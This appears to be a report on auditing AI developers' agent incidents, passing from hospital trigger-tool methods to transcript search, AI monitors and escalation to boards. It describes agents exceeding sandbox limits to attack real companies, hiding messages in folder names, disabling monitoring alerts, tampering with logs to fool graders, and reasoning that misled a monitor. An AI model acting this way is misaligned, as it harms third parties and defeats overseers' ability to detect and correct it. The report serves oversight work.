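Some events leave no ticket, revoked password or complaint. For example, an agent might log in to a stranger's server, find nothing useful and go back to its task. The only trace would be in the run's transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. Hospitals have a similar problem with harm that appears only in patient charts, and their method of searching charts is a good starting point. But that method works because harm to patients is common, so an auditor who copied it exactly would probably miss the rarest and most serious AI events.

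### How hospitals search patient records

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit organisation, developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003 to measure how often medical care harms patients. Harm here means an unintended physical injury that needs extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that leads to death. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, describe the steps:

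1. Every two weeks, the hospital draws ten records at random from adults who stayed at least 24 hours. It uses only completed records of patients who left more than 30 days earlier, because a return to hospital within 30 days is itself a trigger.
2. Two reviewers, often nurses, separately search each record for triggers on a fixed list. They start with the most useful parts, such as discharge codes and medication records, and do not read from front to back.
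3. When reviewers find a trigger, they read the nearby notes to see whether care harmed the patient. For example, flumazenil reverses the effect of some sedatives, so a dose of it may mean that the patient had received too much sedative. Most triggers turn out not to involve harm.
4. Reviewers stop after 20 minutes, however long the record is.
5. They grade any harm from E to I.
6. The two reviewers compare their findings and agree on a summary. A physician, who has not reviewed the records, questions them and makes the final decision.

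| Grade | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|
| E | Temporary, and needed treatment |
| F | Temporary, and caused or prolonged a hospital stay |
| G | Permanent |
| H | Needed treatment to keep the patient alive |
| I | Contributed to death |

Grades A to D exist for errors that harmed nobody, but the tool leaves them out.

The time limit protects the random sample. In early tests, reviewers tended to choose short, easy records, which would have biased the results. With a limit, a long record takes no more effort than a short one, but reviewers miss some of the events in long records. Griffin and Resar accept this because they want to track the rate of harm over time, which doesn't require finding every event. Missed events are a bigger problem for an auditor looking for unreported incidents, since one of them could be the most serious of the year.

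### How much harm hospitals' own systems missed

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records. The records came from three large US hospitals with well-developed safety programmes.

| Method | Harm events found |
|---|---|
| Trigger review | 354 |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 |
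| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 |

The three methods found 393 events, of which staff had reported about 1%. At one hospital, the researchers also compared the methods with a fuller review of each patient's entire file. Trigger review had identified 94.9% of the patients who were harmed, and voluntary reports none.

These results probably make the tool look somewhat better than it is. IHI partly funded the study and had links to all the researchers. The fuller review also relied on written records, so both reviews missed any harm that nobody wrote down. The three counts add up to exactly 393, which could mean that no two methods found the same event. In that case, trigger review found only four of the eight events that contributed to a death, and the search of discharge codes found the other four. But if the researchers credited each event to only one method, the table understates what the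 other methods found.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) tested hospitals' reporting more directly by taking harm events that reviewers had already identified and asking the hospitals whether their own systems had captured them. It published its first results in January 2012 as *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. The hospitals had missed 86% of the events, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026).

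HHS OIG's July 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, covered 266 events and 154 hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals had not captured 49% of the events, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%. That is a clear improvement on 14%, though some of it may come from a wider count, since the follow-up included surveillance systems and the title of the 2012 report mentions only incident reporting.

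In 46% of the missed cases, the reason was that staff had not considered the event to be harm, and in 18% it was that the hospital did not usually record that kind of event. AI developers should expect the same problem, and it may explain why OpenAI's late-May observation went no further.

### Disagreement between reviewers, and preventable harm

The trigger tool's results depend on reviewers' judgement. If a patient bleeds after an operation, one reviewer may blame the surgery and another the disease. Griffin and Resar concede that such decisions are sometimes subjective. Supporters still value the tool because its results are repeatable, and *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* calls it the only method that can measure harm reproducibly across any hospital system.

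They also report that training and monthly meetings keep reviewers highly consistent, but they do not recommend that individual hospitals study reviewer consistency exhaustively. A hospital might therefore not know how much its own reviewers disagree. If its harm rate rose after new reviewers took over, the new reviewers might just be stricter. Classen and colleagues avoided this problem by using one team for all three hospitals, so their study doesn't show whether two teams would reach the same result.

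An AI auditor should save each reviewer's decisions before the two talk, then measure their agreement with kappa, as in blind re-grading. In the final check, a physician who sees only the summary can reject a doubtful event but cannot notice one that both reviewers missed.

The tool is also disputed because it counts harm whether or not anyone could have prevented it, so its total includes complications of good care. A hospital manager might reasonably object that the total is a poor guide to the quality of care. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that nearly half of the harm in the inspector general's first national study was preventable. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that their broad definition partly explains why they found harm in a third of admissions, when some earlier studies had found it in fewer than 4%.

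Griffin and Resar count events whether or not they were preventable, because opinions about what is preventable change, which would make the trend meaningless. Their rule also suits AI incidents. If reviewers could leave out unpreventable events, a manager could argue that nobody could have foreseen the agents' use of an unknown flaw in Artifactory, and the event would not be counted. Investigators should decide separately whether someone could have prevented it.

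### From patient charts to agent runs

A search of an AI developer's records has to include near misses, which the hospital tool does not count, so reviewers should use the company's own written definitions and grading criteria instead of the tool's. They would review one finished run at a time, together with its network logs and the transcripts of any other agents it started.

The 20-minute limit also needs to change. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company by mistake during a hacking exercise. The model took more than 2,000 actions and found the company's website only at action 1,816. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each action would have reached action 240 after 20 minutes.

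Software should therefore search the whole transcript for triggers, so that reviewers can spend their 20 minutes on the passages around them. If those passages suggest an event, the reviewer should take as long as necessary. Long runs must stay in the sample because they can be the riskiest. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to use the message board.

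A first list of triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | What it may mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or unexpected network call | The agent is looking for a way out | Software checks for updates on its own |
| Use of an unfamiliar credential | The agent found or stole a password | The exercise includes planted passwords |
| Run stopped by hand | An engineer saw something worrying | The run had a bug or cost too much |
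| Monitor flag closed without comment | Nobody investigated the flag | Staff recognised a common false alarm |
| New folders in shared storage | Agents are leaving messages | A program is saving temporary files |
| Repeated attempts to give up | The task is broken, and the agent may look elsewhere | The task is merely hard |

The last two come from real cases. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote messages to one another in folder names. At Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine.

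The list of triggers has to fit the environment. In a sealed test, any successful connection to a public internet address strongly suggests that something is wrong. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In that test, the same trigger could have flagged every run.

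Auditors can also sample more runs from the tasks most likely to cause trouble. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, its hacking test, had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Auditors who oversample such tasks should record how much more likely each run was to be chosen, so that they can correct for it when they estimate how common events are overall.

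### Measuring what the triggers catch and miss

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a quarter and 400 of them contain at least one trigger. Reviewers check all 400, which takes about 133 person-hours, and confirm 20 events. The triggers' precision, the share of marked runs that contain an event, is 20 / 400 = 5%.

Each trigger also has its own precision. Some runs contain several triggers, so the rows below add up to more than 400 runs and 20 events.

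| Trigger | Runs marked | Events confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked network call | 250 | 8 | 3% |
| Unfamiliar credential | 40 | 9 | 23% |
| Run stopped by hand | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Flag closed without comment | 60 | 5 | 8% |

The first trigger causes most of the work. Making it ignore calls to a few addresses that ordinary software often contacts would be better than dropping it. If four of its eight events had no other trigger, dropping it would lose a fifth of the events the search found.

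To estimate how many events the triggers missed, which precision does not measure, reviewers read a random sample of the 9,600 runs without a trigger. If they read 600 and find one event, the estimate is 16 missed events, because each sampled run represents 16 runs. The triggers would then have caught 20 of an estimated 36 events, or 56%.

This estimate is very rough because it comes from a single event. A 95% confidence interval for the number of missed events runs from 1 to 89, so the triggers may have caught anything from 18% to 95% of events. If the reviewers had found nothing in the 600 runs, the triggers could still have missed as many as 48 events. The board should see these ranges. The auditors should also study the missed event, since it may suggest a new trigger.

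### Anthropic's search of its own evaluations

The largest published search of this kind so far began on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic looked through records of its cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents:

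- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name matched that of its fictional target.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and identified the three incidents by the second day. It notified its evaluation partner and the affected organisations on July 27, but had not yet reached one of those organisations when it published its findings on July 30.

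The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks, so auditors who compared the incident register with tickets and complaints would probably have missed the incidents.

The July search was still incomplete because the AI agents used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving the early version of Opus 4.6. The total is now seven runs in four incidents.

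The figure of 141,006 offers limited reassurance because a search covers only the transcripts on its list. Auditors should check that list against an independent count, such as the number of runs with processing time recorded on the company's computers. Short retention would also shrink the list, since a 90-day limit would have removed the January run by August.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic does not say how many less severe events it found, so an auditor would ask for that number and check whether those events are in the register.

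### Why a random sample would have missed them

Random samples work in hospitals because harm is common. In the three hospitals that Classen and colleagues studied, 20 records a month would include six or seven patients who had suffered harm. In Anthropic's July search, one run in about 23,500 was a problem run. A reviewer who read 20 runs a month would need 98 years on average to find one.

A larger sample helps surprisingly little. If auditors choose n of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance that they miss all six is approximately

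(1 − n / 141,006)^6

A sample of 300 runs has about a 1.3% chance of including at least one problem run. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditors would need to review about 55,000 runs. At 20 minutes each, that is about nine person-years of work, or 18 if two people review every run.

Even then, the auditors would probably miss some of the incidents. Each run would have a 39% chance of being in the sample, so they would have a 61% chance of missing the one in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. To have a 95% chance of including that run, they would have to read 95% of the runs.

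Triggers make the search manageable. Suppose a scan for public internet addresses had marked 2,000 of the runs, including five of the six problem runs. A random sample of 300 marked runs would have a 56% chance of including at least one of those five. Reviewers who read all 2,000 would see all five, which would take about 670 hours.

Random samples are still useful for common events. If 2% of runs contain a minor breach, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly include several, and the auditors can estimate the rate. They can also use the sample as the independent list that capture-recapture needs.

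### AI models as first reviewers

Anthropic's wider search covered 9.2 million transcripts, too many for people to read. At 20 minutes each, reading them would have taken about 1,500 people a full year. Some developers now have AI models read transcripts first and pass suspicious ones to staff.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI retrospectively reviewed millions of rollouts (individual runs of a model during training or evaluation) in this way. The review found trends that no ticket would have shown. In one training run, for example, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. A person reading a few hundred transcripts could easily have missed the change.

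But OpenAI already knew what to look for, and had improved the review's recall (the share of real events that a search finds) for the kinds of behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. A model tuned to find messages in folder names might overlook agents that communicate through a public wiki. A fair test would leave one kind of behaviour out of the tuning and check whether the model still finds it.

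The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that pages staff constantly would also have paged them that early. Even an earlier page might not have prevented the breach, since staff had investigated an alert on June 27 and let the run continue.

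Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the transcripts of its July incidents and found a more specific weakness. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor mostly treated its activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only its instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

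Removing the reasoning doesn't always improve detection. The monitor flagged the internal research model only when it could read the reasoning, where the model had written about the harm it noticed. Auditors should therefore have the AI reviewer read each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and send it to a person if either reading raises a flag. This doubles the computation and produces more false alarms, but each reading alone would have missed one of these incidents.

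Anthropic also used Claude to review Claude's transcripts, and models from the same family may make the same mistakes. Adding a model from another developer as a second reviewer could help. To keep the transcripts confidential, the company could use a model it can download and run on its own machines.

Agents may also write text meant to mislead an AI reviewer. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to fool the automated graders of their work, for example by tampering with their message logs. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Auditors should still compare a sample of transcripts with network logs that the agents could not alter.

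### Checking the AI reviewer

Suppose an AI reviewer reads 100,000 runs, 50 of which contain an event. It finds 40 of the 50 and raises about 1,000 false alarms. People can check all 1,040 flags in about 350 hours. The ten events it missed are a harder problem, because they are among nearly 99,000 unflagged runs that nobody expects to read. Reading a random 1,000 of those runs gives only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten.

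Planting events is more efficient. Schuett similarly suggests having an engineer break a policy. If the auditors add 40 transcripts with known events to the records and the AI reviewer flags 32 of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 91%. The team that runs the reviewer should not know which transcripts the auditors planted.

Real incidents are too few to supply 40 such transcripts, but simulations can provide more. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs. Transcripts of such runs would be useful as planted events, although Anthropic warns that results from simulations may not carry over to real systems. Auditors should mix in harmless transcripts from the same exercise, so that the reviewer can't score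 well by flagging everything that looks artificial.

Planted events test only for things the auditors have already imagined. People should also read a few dozen runs from start to finish each quarter, without using a list of triggers or seeing the AI reviewer's verdict. Hospital reviewers count harm even when no trigger led them to it. An auditor who finds an event this way can add a new trigger and search the older runs again.

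## Following a warning from first observer to board

Staff can notice and record a dangerous event but still fail to stop it, because the warning reaches someone with authority in a weaker form or not at all. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

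A company that missed a warning sign may need better monitors or training, while one that ignored it may need to change who makes decisions or what it rewards them for. An auditor can often tell which happened by using a tracing test, which follows a warning from the person or monitor that first raised it to the last person who heard it.

### Tracing a warning

The auditor reconstructs the timeline of hand-offs from paging logs, tickets, chat messages and phone records. For each hand-off, the auditor records who received the warning, what they were told, what they had the power to decide, and why they did or did not pass it on. Interviews should come after the timeline is complete, because people who know how an event ended tend to remember their doubts as clearer than they were.

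The choice of which warnings to trace matters most. If auditors trace only incidents that executives discussed, every trace will reach an executive and escalation will appear to work well. Most of the sample should come from warnings that stopped lower down, such as alerts that on-call staff dismissed or a worried chat message that nobody answered. The team that saw OpenAI's agents using a message board in late May may have left only a record of this kind.

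Some warnings never reach a person. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The auditor should compare the monitor's log of detections with the alerts staff received, and look for hours when the monitor recorded nothing.

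Some warnings also stop early in formal reporting routes. Under OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework, researchers send cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The auditor should trace the cases these leaders turned down as well as those they accepted.

The invented trace below begins with an alert early on a Saturday.

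| Time | Who received it | What they were told | What they could decide | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat 02:10 | On-call engineer | An agent wrote an unusual file to a shared folder | Open a ticket | Read the alert at 02:40 and found a password in the file |
| Sat 03:15 | Duty manager | Agents in four separate runs have opened a file containing a password, and may have used it | Stop any run | Left it until Monday |
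| Mon 09:30 | Head of evaluations | An agent left a password in a shared folder | Stop any evaluation | Had the password changed |
| Mon 17:00 | Chief executive | "Exposed password replaced" | Stop anything | Nothing |

The warning took 65 minutes to reach the duty manager, who had the authority to stop the runs, but they continued all weekend. The auditor needs to find out why the manager waited. Perhaps the manager thought that only the head of evaluations could stop a run, or had stopped one in the spring and been criticised for it. Clearer rules would help if the manager misunderstood who could stop a run, but probably not if the manager feared being criticised again.

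By Monday evening, the message no longer mentioned agents, so the chief executive would probably assume that an employee had been careless. This could happen without anyone lying, because each person passed on only the part that seemed to need action.

### Measuring delay and lost information

Four measures let auditors compare traces:

- **Time to acknowledge** runs from the alert to the moment a named person accepts responsibility for it. An automatic reply doesn't count.
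- **Time to a person able to stop the work** runs from the alert to the moment it reaches someone who has both the authority and the system access to stop it.
- **Share closed without written reasons** covers every warning that staff closed. "False positive" chosen from a menu is not a reason. "Scheduled backup, job number checked" is.
- **Information lost** is the share of important facts in the first full note that are missing from the executive summary.

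An average of the second measure can mislead if it leaves out warnings that never reached anyone who could stop the work. Suppose blind reviewers decide that 20 warnings should have reached such a person. Twelve did, after 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 60, 90, 120, 180 and 300 minutes. The median of those 12 is 40 minutes. If the auditor also counts the eight that never arrived, as infinitely late, the median is 150 minutes. The report should give the 150-minute median and state that 40% of the warnings never arrived.

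To measure lost information, one auditor reads only the first full note and lists the facts that could change a decision. Another then looks for those facts in the later messages. In the example, the list would contain three facts: an agent exposed a password, agents in four separate runs opened the file, and they may have used the password. The chief executive's summary contains only part of the first fact. The list has to be short because a good summary leaves out many details, such as server names. The second auditor should also mark where the level of certainty changed. "We don't know whether they used it" can easily become "no sign that they used it" when nobody has checked.

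### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

After the intrusion, OpenAI announced rules for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, which examine an agent's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI's goal is for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

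Under the pause rule, staff who are unsure whether an alert is false must pause the run. To let the run continue on June 27, the on-call staff would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done after tracing it to the agents' message board. The rule would also have shortened the response on July 19. With 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 to decide, the pause would have come by 13:03, more than four and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs.

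But the time limits apply to alerts from chain-of-thought monitors. The June 27 alert came from a network security tool, and the late-May warning came from employees. OpenAI says a broader protocol will cover what staff notice as well as what monitors detect, but gives no time limits for it. An auditor should check whether the same time limits now apply to network alerts and engineers' messages.

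The clocks can also leave out some of the delay. Suppose an agent breaks out at 01:00 on a Sunday, the monitor detects it at 01:20, the system pages an engineer at 01:45, and the engineer answers at 02:05. Notification took 25 minutes and met the goal. The engineer must pause the run by 02:15 if the decision period starts with the page, or by 02:35 if it starts with the answer. Neither version counts the 20 minutes before detection. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

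OpenAI also promised to say who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart, and to set a response for each level of severity. In August it was still developing both, so an auditor should ask for the finished documents. The auditor should also trace a restart separately, because the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board when evaluations resumed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI applies this to restarts, the auditor can check that documentation.

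Stopping a run has become much faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November that gives every research job an ID and cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Nearly all the remaining delay is therefore in noticing a problem and deciding to stop the run. If Control Room fails, every job loses model output. Control Room also records each stopped job as terminated, which gives auditors better evidence than a manager's message that the run had stopped. Cutting off the model doesn't necessarily stop programs that an agent has already started elsewhere, so responders still have to look for those.

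### A test of 25 alerts

Auditors can test whether such rules work by tracing 25 warnings from the past quarter.

| Source | Number |
|---|---|
| Severe alerts that paged staff | 7 |
| Alerts that on-call staff closed themselves | 9 |
| Concerns that employees raised | 5 |
| Harmless test alerts planted by the auditors | 4 |

Within the first three groups, the auditors choose at random. At least 12 of the 25 should fall at night or on a weekend, and three within half an hour of a shift change. If agents run all week, about three-quarters of their hours fall outside a 40-hour working week, so testing only during office hours would mostly miss the conditions in which staff work. At least two of the planted alerts should arrive at night. One senior manager outside the response team needs to know about them so that a test doesn't set off a real emergency.

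| Question | Evidence that passes | Evidence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the alert, and when? | Delivery log and a named person's reply | A ticket opened the next morning |
| Could that person stop the run? | Written authority, and system access that worked that night | A senior job title |
| Why did they close it? | A reason written at the time, with the check they made | An explanation written after the audit began |
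| Did the run stop? | A system record of the last model output | A chat message that says "pausing now" |

A severe alert passes if staff met the company's time limits and either proved it false or paused the run. A minor alert passes if someone with the right knowledge closed it for a written reason that fits the facts. For the whole test, the auditors might require every severe or planted alert to pass and allow two failures among the other 14. They should have blind reviewers grade those 14 first, in case on-call staff closed a severe alert as a minor one.

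Even if the 25 alerts were a simple random sample and all passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. With three failures, it could be from about 3% to 31%. The test is better at finding particular breakdowns than at estimating how common they are, so one severe alert that waited until Monday counts as a finding even if the other 24 passed.

For closed alerts, the auditor should also check what staff did afterwards. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), criticises OpenAI's security team for knowing that agents were exploiting Artifactory and not adding monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this negligence, but the public evidence doesn't establish that, because outsiders don't know what the team proposed or who turned it down. Still, someone who lets a run continue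 despite a doubt should at least arrange to have it watched more closely, and the auditor should check whether they did.

Outsiders may soon be able to repeat part of this test. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, access to flagged behaviours and records of interventions. Apollo is to judge whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. The same records could show how long staff took to intervene.

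### What developers publish about escalation

Most developers publish too little for an outsider to tell who would hear about an incident, or how soon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's existing incident response plan, which it is now expanding to include its new rules. The plan covers warnings from monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press, and has procedures for grading an event and notifying "appropriate internal teams". The published description doesn't specify internal time limits or who may stop the work.

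In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers. For escalation procedures, they gave NVIDIA 75% because it commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received 50% for their incident protocols. xAI also received 50%, as its steps were more detailed but all discretionary. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 10% or less. The researchers scored what companies had written, so a developer might have procedures that its policy omits or might not use those it describes. Some of the policies have since changed.

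Companies gave more detail when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an index of AI developers' safety practices, asked them directly about incident response in its survey. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a written plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill in the past year. OpenAI reported escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. These are the companies' own answers, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue. An auditor would want to see the roster for a particular Sunday and the record of the last drill.

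### Escalation criteria tested on real incidents

Staff can follow an escalation policy perfectly and still miss serious events if its criteria are poor. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applies them to ten documented incidents. The criteria include whether AI caused the event, how severe the harm was, whether the event shares a root cause with earlier ones, and whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness. A few kinds of event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), warrant immediate escalation, even before any harm appears.

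Five incidents met the criteria for escalation, two met those for a lower-level alert, and three met neither. One of those three was itself a failure to escalate a credible warning. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, and worked poorly on harm that built up from many small cases. For example, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, but a reviewer who graded each image separately might rate every one as moderate. The criteria caught this case only because they allowed reviewers to group events with a common cause.

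The researchers designed the criteria, chose the incidents and did the grading, so the results don't establish how often other people would make the right decision. Their criteria are also meant for governments and international bodies, but the point about grouping still applies inside a company. The late-May observation and the June 27 alert, for example, were more significant together than separately. An auditor can test this by giving a reviewer several related low-grade alerts, first separately and then as a group, and checking whether the company's policy would ever have brought them together.

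For ongoing harm, such as a chatbot worsening some users' mental health, Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when the rate or severity changes abnormally. They borrow the idea from banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses pass a set limit. A developer could treat minor misbehaviour in training the same way. If agents typically try to get round a restriction eight times a week and one week they try 21 times, someone senior should hear about it, even if every attempt failed.

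### False stops and alert fatigue

Strict rules may lead staff to stop valuable work over false alarms, but a pause is still worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose pausing an evaluation for a few hours costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and would prevent a $5 million loss from an undetected break-in. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a real break-in is above 0.4%. For a large training run where a pause costs $500,000, the threshold is 10%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that companies should stop small evaluations readily and spend more effort on quick checks before stopping their largest runs.

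Stopping late can be far more disruptive than stopping early. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that, after the intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and held back its largest planned run for longer. After an agent got around network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A brief pause in June would have disrupted less work, though on its own it might only have delayed the intrusion.

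Alert fatigue is a more serious problem than the disruption from each pause. People who receive many false alarms stop reading them carefully, so a more sensitive monitor can make a company less safe. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of real events and sends five pages a shift, and staff respond properly to 95% of the pages about real events. The company catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of events. Engineers then adjust the monitor to detect 95% of events, but it now sends 50 pages a shift. Staff respond properly to only 60% of the pages about real events, so the company catches 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of events.

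The auditor should check whether reviewers respond more slowly or give shorter reasons as the number of pages rises. Grouping related alerts and fixing the causes of common false alarms help reduce fatigue. Hiring more reviewers also helps, but adds to the cost of monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring increases the computing power OpenAI uses during development by 20%. If managers respond to fatigue by raising the alert threshold, the auditor should ask which real events the new threshold would have missed.

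### How warnings fail to reach a board

General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while someone was driving, and its board heard of the problem only after managers had decided on the recall. When the switch slipped, the engine would cut out and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. The board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why a recall had taken until 2014. In his report that year, he found that engineers had classed the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, which kept it out of the faster process for safety defects, and that the problem had gone through many committees.

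Valukas described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and nobody carried it out. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. An auditor could have confirmed that the right people had met, but would have found very little when asking what each meeting decided, who had to do it and by when.

Delaware law, which governs the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic and many other US companies incorporated there, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of central risks, and not to knowingly ignore the warnings it brings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued its directors after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. According to the complaint, no board committee oversaw food safety,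 the board had no regular time for discussing it, and management's reports of contamination did not appear in the minutes.

Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers decided for themselves what safety information the board received, and that directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

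In both cases, the court assumed at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, and neither ruling found the directors liable. The legal standard is low, since a board can meet it with a good-faith effort and still oversee safety badly. The rulings are useful to auditors mainly as a guide to what to look for: a committee responsible for safety, a regular place for safety on the board's agenda, and a rule on which events management must report to the board.

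### Testing what the board heard and did

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out part of this structure. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. An auditor would check whether the committee hears about recommendations that leaders rejected. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic 75% for reporting risks to senior managers and boards, but the reports they cite cover models' capabilities and safeguards, and are no substitute for reports on incidents.

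To test the reporting, the auditor takes every event graded High or Critical during the year and looks for it in the board's papers and minutes. A result might look like this:

| What the auditor finds | Events |
|---|---|
| Graded High or Critical in the register | 12 |
| Appears in a board or committee paper | 9 |
| The paper includes the facts that made the event serious | 6 |
| The minutes record a question or discussion | 4 |
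| The minutes record a decision or a request for follow-up | 2 |

Three events never reached the board, and another three reached it without the important facts. Management failed in those six cases. The board was properly informed of the other six, but only two led to recorded action. The lack of recorded action on the remaining four may be reasonable if management had already fixed the problem, so the auditor should read the board papers before criticising the directors.

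Minutes are often short because lawyers advise it, so minutes that record no questions don't prove that nobody asked any. The auditor can interview directors and look for signs of a real discussion, such as a later paper that answers a director's question. Dates also matter because an event the day after a quarterly committee meeting could wait 90 days unless the company has a rule for telling directors sooner.

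The auditor should then run the test in reverse, tracing reassuring statements in the board papers back to the original records. If a paper states that staff handled every severe alert within the time limit, the auditor should ask to see the list of severe alerts, and ask who compiled it and whether anyone downgraded an alert after it missed the limit.

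## Testing whether authorities were notified on time

By law, AI developers must report certain incidents to an authority within days, or sometimes hours. To check whether a company met the deadline, an auditor has to know which law applied, whether the event was serious enough to report and when the notification period began. The start of that period is often the hardest to establish, because staff usually learn about an event gradually.

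Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI agents break out, and that governments are demanding change. Auditors should therefore examine decisions not to report at least as closely as the reports.

### What each law requires

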